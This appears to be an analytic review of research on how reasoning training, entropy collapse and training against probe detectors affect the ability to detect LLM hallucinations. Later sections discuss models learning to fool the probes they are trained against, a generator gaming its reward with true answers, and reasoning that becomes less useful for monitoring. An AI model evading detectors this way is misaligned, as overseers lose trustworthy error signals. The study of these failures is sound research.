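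Reasoning can even add errors. Step-by-step reasoning made the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning less truthful on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers fell from 56% to 21%.

### Models trained to reason

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training a model to reason at length. The first fine-tunes the model on worked examples of reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The second uses only the fine-tuning, and the third uses only the reinforcement learning.

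The researchers put each TriviaQA question to a model ten times and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as its confidence. The table compares four reasoning models with versions that lack the reasoning training:

| Reasoning model | Training route | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% → 70.8% | 0.146 → 0.120 |
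| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 54.5% → 34.4% | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 60.6% → 62.3% | 0.110 → 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | 64.3% → 58.6% | 0.112 → 0.127 |

In Qwen3-14B, accuracy on these questions rose slightly while calibration error grew by two-thirds, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of calibration.

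Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages improves calibration and that using either alone damages it. The evidence is thin because only one of the four models went through both. The models were also released by other groups and differ in their training data and much else, so the choice of stages may not be the cause.

Their claim that the damage extends to the models' activations is doubtful. They trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly, and report that the probes became less accurate after either single-stage route. But nine of the ten probe accuracies match the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA to the first decimal place. For example, one model answers 15.5% of the questions correctly, and its probe's reported accuracy is also 15.5%. A probe that always predicted that this model would answer incorrectly would be right about 84.5% of the time, so the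 published figures probably contain a mistake.

One of their examples suggests that detectors could also look for uncertainty in a model's written reasoning. Asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a DeepSeek model chose Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but wrote that it wasn't entirely confident. Its final answer named Fred Hager and expressed no doubt. A detector that compared the reasoning with the answer could have caught both the switch and the missing doubt. Such mismatches appeared in only 1% to 5% of the wrong answers they examined, so this check would catch few errors by itself. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning written by its GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring.

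### Entropy collapse

The way reinforcement learning assigns rewards can make a model's answers more uniform. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program scores them. Training then raises the probability of tokens in solutions that score above the group's average and lowers it for tokens in the rest. As probability concentrates on the successful tokens, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities can fall close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

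In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model generally gave its right solutions a higher probability per token than its wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them.

The researchers then changed the amount of entropy directly by adding a term to the training objective:

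new objective = GRPO objective + α × entropy

A positive α rewards variety and a negative one penalises it. Both the overconfidence and the narrowing of the gap were worse than in ordinary training when α was −0.001, milder at 0.001 and milder still at 0.002. This is better evidence than a comparison of released models because only α changed, while the model and data stayed the same.

A smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that a detector will do worse. If training halved both the gap and the spread of the scores, right and wrong solutions would overlap as much as before and the AUROC would stay the same, although a threshold set before training would be in the wrong place. Jin and colleagues infer from the narrower gap that right and wrong solutions became harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but measuring the AUROC would test it more directly.

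### Better calibration with a worse detector

A model's confidence can become better calibrated but less useful for finding errors. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They drew 16 answers to each question and measured confidence in an answer by the share of samples that agreed with it. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

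This can happen because only AUROC measures whether right answers rank above wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Before training, it gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 60% to the rest. After training, it gives 70% to all of them.

| | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first half | 90% | 25 | 25 | 40 points |
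| Before, second half | 60% | 15 | 35 | 30 points |
| After, all answers | 70% | 40 | 60 | 30 points |

Matta and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root. Here that measure falls from 0.354 to 0.30 because the model is less overconfident on average, but AUROC also falls, from 0.60 to 0.50. Before training, withholding the second half would have removed 35 errors along with 15 right answers. After training, the confidence scores provide no basis for choosing which answers to withhold.

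According to the paper's abstract, this kind of training makes confidence more useful. But the paper's definition of usefulness includes the ability to separate right from wrong answers, and that ability disappeared in this comparison. The size of the fall is uncertain because the test used 200 questions. If a third of the answers were right, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.04. The original model's confidence was also barely informative.

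*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that AUROC is less useful than calibration once a system is deployed, because it ignores whether confidence values match how often the model is correct. This is true for a user who reads "80% sure" and has to decide whether to act, but not for a detector that withholds the least certain answers, since an engineer can set its threshold on labelled examples whatever the scale of the scores. The paper's case for calibration is that it would make a model's mistakes stand out from its correct answers, but that depends on how the scores rank the answers, which is what AUROC measures.

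They also discuss the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model can't perfect this score by giving every answer the same confidence, but in the example above the score still improves after training, from 0.355 to 0.33 (lower is better). The loss in error detection shows up only if an engineer first corrects the confidence levels to match the measured accuracy, which is 50% and 30% for the two halves before training and 40% for all answers after it. The score then worsens from 0.23 to 0.24. Developers who want to know how training has affected error detection should therefore report AUROC as well as calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

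### Evidence that the damage is smaller or absent

Post-training doesn't always harm calibration by much. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately tried to harm it by training Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, a penalty for contradicting them, and a bonus for confident language. Despite the paper's title, calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

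The model may have been hard to train this way, since it corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled beforehand. Longer training or another model might give a different result.

Sahoo also corrected each model's probabilities by fitting a formula to 200 labelled answers. For the model trained to agree, this cut calibration error to 0.042, compared with 0.060 for the original model after the same correction. He emphasises that a third model, fine-tuned on ordinary factual questions, did slightly better at 0.037, but the comparison with the original model shows no sign of lasting damage. This kind of correction can fix overconfidence, but if it only stretches or shifts a single confidence score, the answers keep the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

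Findings on whether reasoning harms calibration also conflict. Cheng and colleagues found larger calibration errors with reasoning in most of their settings, while Matta and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. The two groups measured different things. Matta and colleagues compared complete responses, which preserves disagreement that arises during the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues rescaled detector scores to run from 0 to 1. These scores aren't probabilities, so a gap between them and accuracy is hard to interpret.

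Calibration can also improve simply because the model gets more answers right. A model that is 70% confident and 45% accurate has a calibration gap of 25 points. If reasoning raises its accuracy to 50% without changing its confidence, the gap shrinks to 20 points, but the remaining errors are no easier to find.

### Keeping wrong answers varied

Developers may be able to preserve the signal during training without losing accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured their model's entropy on 1,000 problems before training and set that value as a minimum. Whenever entropy fell below the minimum, the training objective rewarded variety, and the reward grew at each step until entropy recovered. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than with ordinary training, where accuracy levelled off after entropy collapsed.

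Other changes to training also helped. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Loosening the limit on increases prevented the collapse in entropy, because unlikely tokens from successful solutions could then gain more probability. More varied training problems also kept entropy higher. A model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000 but had lower entropy. A developer who chose the smaller set to save money might therefore get a similarly accurate model whose errors are harder to detect.

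Keeping entropy high may still hurt performance on some tasks. Across the training runs, coding accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower (rank correlation −0.89). This is only a correlation, and the model was trained solely on mathematics, but it is a reason to test each task separately.

A reward for entropy also encourages variety in both right and wrong answers. In the example at the start of this section, the best result came from making only the learned answers more uniform. A developer could aim for that by rewarding variety only among answers that a grader has marked wrong. The main risk is that the variety would spread to right answers. If the model answered the 700 learned questions correctly 95% of the time instead of 99%, it would make 28 more errors before the check, and the number of right answers that pass the detector would fall from 659 to 515.

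## Training a model on its own error detector

A developer can use a detector to train the same model that the detector checks. The detector is then used in two layers, training and detection, and a gain in one may reduce the gain from the other. If training mostly removes the errors that the detector would have caught, the model improves but the detector has fewer errors left to catch.

### From a flagged claim to a reward

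Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to repair false claims in its own answers. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They used long factual questions from Obeso and colleagues' dataset, and their system processes each answer in five steps:

1. **Locate.** One probe marks the claims that could be checked, such as names, dates and numbers. An answer contains about 64.
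2. **Classify.** Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and the system flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. **Repair.** In a separate context, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. **Score.** A further probe estimates whether the repair succeeded. Corrections and retractions each have their own probe.
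5. **Train.** Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring repairs more likely.

A good correction earns more than a good retraction, which is easier to write, and maintaining a claim earns nothing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the probes' training data by labelling about five million claims with the help of web search and grading some 660,000 repairs. The probes learned to predict those labels. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini.

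When the trained model answers a question, the system can insert each repair directly after the flagged claim and let the model continue. In the best version, the model writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim, each of which maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. The system picks the most common of these three types, then inserts the repair of that type with the highest probe score.

### Where the 58% comes from

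On 999 test questions, the best version reduced hallucinations by 58%. Ten points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from the effect of inserted repairs on the text that followed, and 13 from the repairs resolving the flagged errors. The first ten points were a side effect, because training rewarded only the repairs.

Correcting a mistake early can keep later claims from building on it. The repairs may also make the model more cautious. It made about 59 claims per answer with repairs in the text, compared with 64 without them.

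This table compares the variants by error counts calculated from the published results. The counts include correct claims that the system wrongly retracted or changed.

| Training | Repairs | Errors left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.5 | – |
| Probe rewards | None | 15.8 | 10% |
| None | Kept separate | 16.4 | 6% |
| Probe rewards | Kept separate | 12.0 | 31% |
| None | In the text | 12.0 | 31% |
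| Probe rewards | In the text | 7.6 | 57% |
| Probe rewards | In the text, best of 32 | 7.4 | 58% |

The untrained model with repairs in the text did as well as the trained model with repairs kept separate. These setups differ in both training and where the repairs go, so comparing them can't show how training and monitoring interact. The split into 10, 35 and 13 points can't show this either, because each part is measured with the earlier parts in place. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the paper, puts the effect of repairs on later text at about 25 points for the untrained model, compared with 35 for the trained one.

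The table contains two four-cell tests. In the first, which inserts one repair per flagged claim in the text, training alone removes 1.8 errors per answer, monitoring alone removes 5.5, and the two together remove 9.9. The ratio is 0.70, so the layers are clearly complementary. In the second, which keeps repairs separate, the ratio is 0.81. The 58% version has no such test, because Prasad and colleagues didn't try the untrained model with the best of 32 repairs inserted in the text.

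Much of this complementarity arises because the model's trained skill at correcting or retracting false claims has no effect unless something flags them. The original model successfully corrected or retracted 21% of the false claims that the probes flagged, while the trained model did so for 56%. This is good evidence for training a model to respond to a detector, but it doesn't show whether the detector works as well after training.

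Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded repairs reduced errors less, by 39% with repairs in the text and by almost nothing without them. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own written verdicts on its repairs instead of the probes, and training on those verdicts made the model hallucinate more.

### One grader for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final results, using the same instructions and search tools it had used to label the training data. Training may therefore have rewarded bad repairs that Gemini tends to accept, and Gemini would then have graded those repairs as successes in the final test. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

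A retraction also counts as a success, although the user learns only that the claim was unreliable. In the best version, the system corrected 22% of the flagged errors, retracted 36%, and left the other 42% unresolved.

A model could lower its error count by saying less, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training against hallucination can lead models to do this. Prasad and colleagues found that training barely changed the number of claims in their model's ordinary answers, which averaged 63.6 before training and 63.4 after. Scores on most general benchmarks also barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

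Inserted repairs derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the model fixed a detail about a Supreme Court case, then wrongly said it had never heard of the case. It spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

Training also weakened a check on false alarms. When the probes flagged a correct claim, the original model kept it 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The loss may be small, because the original model judged its own claims poorly. In the data collected for training, it also kept 39% of the false ones.

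### Why training on a detector might weaken it

Suppose a model writes 1,000 draft answers, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. A detector passes 90% of the right drafts and 20% of the wrong ones, which is 540 right drafts and 80 wrong ones. Training then rewards every draft that passes, until the model writes only drafts that pass, with right and wrong ones in the same 540-to-80 ratio. The model's error rate falls from 40% to 12.9% (80 out of 620). But the detector now passes everything the model writes, so it can't find any of the remaining errors.

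If all questions are equally hard, the developer could have achieved the same 12.9% error rate without training, by redrawing every rejected answer until one passes. The error rate is then 40% with neither method and 12.9% with either one or both, which gives a ratio of 3.1. The two uses of the detector are therefore completely redundant in reducing errors, though training avoids the computation needed for redrawing.

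The result could be worse if training leads the model to produce new kinds of false answers that pass the detector. It could be better if the model learns a general habit, such as not guessing at dates, that removes errors the detector would have missed. The dispute is about which effect is larger in practice.

According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, simple ways of training against a probe lead the model to fool it. The model doesn't have to intend this, because rewarding whatever passes a check favours errors that pass.

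### What the safeguards cover

The main safeguard is a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model writes a repair, the frozen copy processes the text, and the probes score the copy's activations. The trained model can therefore earn a higher reward only by changing its words, not by changing its own activations. The system also penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and the original model checks that each repair is readable and specific.

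Even with these measures, the model could still earn an undeserved reward by writing a bad repair that produces the same activations in the frozen copy as a good one. Gemini's grades suggest that this was not the main effect of training. With repairs kept separate, the share of flagged errors that the model successfully repaired rose from 17% to 52% as it trained on probe scores.

The experiment can't support Goodfire's claim that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations.

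The company also points out that its probes can still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The table shows how many errors the flagging probes caught in answers without inserted repairs, calculated from Prasad and colleagues' results:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Errors caught | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Errors missed | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Share missed | 38% | 39% |

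Detection barely changed, and fewer errors went undetected. But this is a weak test of the objection because the flagging probes only selected claims for repair and never supplied a reward, so training put no direct pressure on the model to avoid being flagged. With repairs in the text, the share of errors missed rose from 38% for the original model to 44% for the trained one, though the number missed per answer fell from about 5.0 to 4.3.

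The probes that score repairs are the ones that training optimised against. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 repairs, running them once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's. The success rate was the same, so a developer doesn't need to keep the original model running to use the probes. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the probes are as useful as they were before training. Their full results allow a rough check, again with repairs kept separate:

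| | One repair | Best of 32 | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17% succeed | 31% succeed | 16% |
| Trained model | 52% succeed | 55% succeed | 6% |

Using the probes to choose among repairs helped much less once the model had been trained on the same probes. The ratio is 1.12, so the two uses overlap somewhat. The objection predicts this, but it would also happen if the trained model's 32 repairs were more alike and left less to choose from. Goodfire cites the gains from sampling more repairs as evidence that the probes' signal is robust, but the largest gains, from up to 256 repairs, came from the untrained model.

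### Keeping a detector out of training

Another response is to train with one set of tools and test with a different set. In its essay, Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final test. It calls all such solutions hypothetical so far. The value of this one would depend on whether the two sets of tools miss different errors.

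*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that researchers should test whether internal measures are any worse. It distinguishes using a probe's score as a reward from sending the training signal back through the probe, which gives the optimiser exact information about how to change the activations to alter the score. The essay's author expects using the score as a reward to be less damaging. One commenter suspects the reverse, because what a model learns from rewards may fool other probes too, but neither of them offers measurements.

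A stronger criticism in the comments is that developers lose an independent check. If they train only on a model's behaviour, they can still examine its activations for signs that the improvement is superficial. Once they train on the activations as well, a probe that finds no errors could mean either that the errors have gone or that the probe no longer detects them. The author replies that other probes or methods might still work. They might, but developers would have to show this for the particular detector they kept out of training.

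### Using hard cases to improve the detector

The same pressure can be useful if it acts on a model that no one will deploy. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a small language model, a generator and a detector. The generator learns to write answers that a set of passages doesn't support, and the detector learns to recognise those answers.

The detector judges each false answer ten times. If it catches the answer in a share r of those attempts, the generator's reward is

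1 − r if r is above zero, and 0 if r is zero

An answer that the detector catches three times out of ten gets a reward of 0.7. An answer gets no reward if the detector always catches it, or if the detector never does, because the detector would have little chance of learning from an answer it never catches. The researchers then freeze the generator and train the detector on the generator's hardest useful answers, mixed with faithful ones. They can repeat the cycle as the detector improves.

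The generator quickly found a loophole. A faithful answer is hard to "catch" because it contains no error, so the generator could earn a high reward by writing true answers that the system would then label false. Yang and colleagues therefore required each rewarded answer either to omit the known correct answer or to introduce a name absent from the question and passages. They also penalised evasive replies. With these rules, nine of ten answers checked by hand were real hallucinations. Without the rule about omissions and new names, none were, yet the average reward was reported as 1.0. (The printed formula can't give more than 0.9 with ten attempts, so the experiment must have differed slightly from the description.)

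The detector got better at finding errors that the generator had not written. On RAGTruth, a detector that reasons before answering improved its average F1 score from 67.4 to 74.3 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels, without the generator, raised the score only to 70.1. A detector that answers directly, which relied more on human labels at the start, improved from 78.9 to 80.5 after one round.

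In a control experiment on a different set of tests, the generator did not adapt. The detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round, then fell to 73.6 in the second. With an adapting generator, the score reached 83.8 and then 84.4. More training on the same kind of false answer can therefore make a detector worse.

Yang and colleagues' method avoids the main objection because users never receive the generator's answers, but it doesn't test what happens to a detector when the model it rewards is deployed. Applying the same cycle to a deployed model might even be risky. The essay on model internals raises the concern that repeatedly retraining a probe while training the model against it could produce a model whose errors no probe can detect.

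### A test that would settle the dispute

The missing measurement is the share of errors a detector misses before and after a model is trained with that detector as its reward, using labels from a source not used in training. People could produce these labels by checking claims from both versions of the model against reliable documents, without knowing which version wrote them. The detector's threshold would need to be set separately for each version so that it wrongly flags the same share of correct claims in both.

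*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) illustrates why the threshold matters. The researchers fitted a probe to distinguish problems whose answers a model could derive from those whose answers it couldn't, then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99 across ten runs, but the average scores for both kinds of problem were now above the original threshold, which would therefore have labelled many underivable problems as derivable. The paper does not report using the probe in the reward, so the result shows how to measure the change but does not test the objection.

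In Prasad and colleagues' system, training reduced errors by 10%, and the flagging probes originally missed 38% of errors. Suppose a version that used those probes as rewards achieved the same reduction. More errors would go unflagged than before only if the probes missed more than about 42% of the remaining errors. Telling 38% from 42% reliably would take about 2,000 labelled errors from each version, or more if errors in the same answer tend to be missed together. To find that many at these error rates, people would have to check 7,000 to 8,000 claims per version.

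The miss rate could also rise because the errors that remain in better models tend to be harder to detect. The experiment therefore needs a second model, trained to the same error rate with rewards from another source, such as Gemini with web search. If the detector misses more errors only in the model trained on the detector's scores, using it as a reward caused the rise. Testing both models with a newly fitted probe and a detector kept out of training would then show whether only the original probe is affected.
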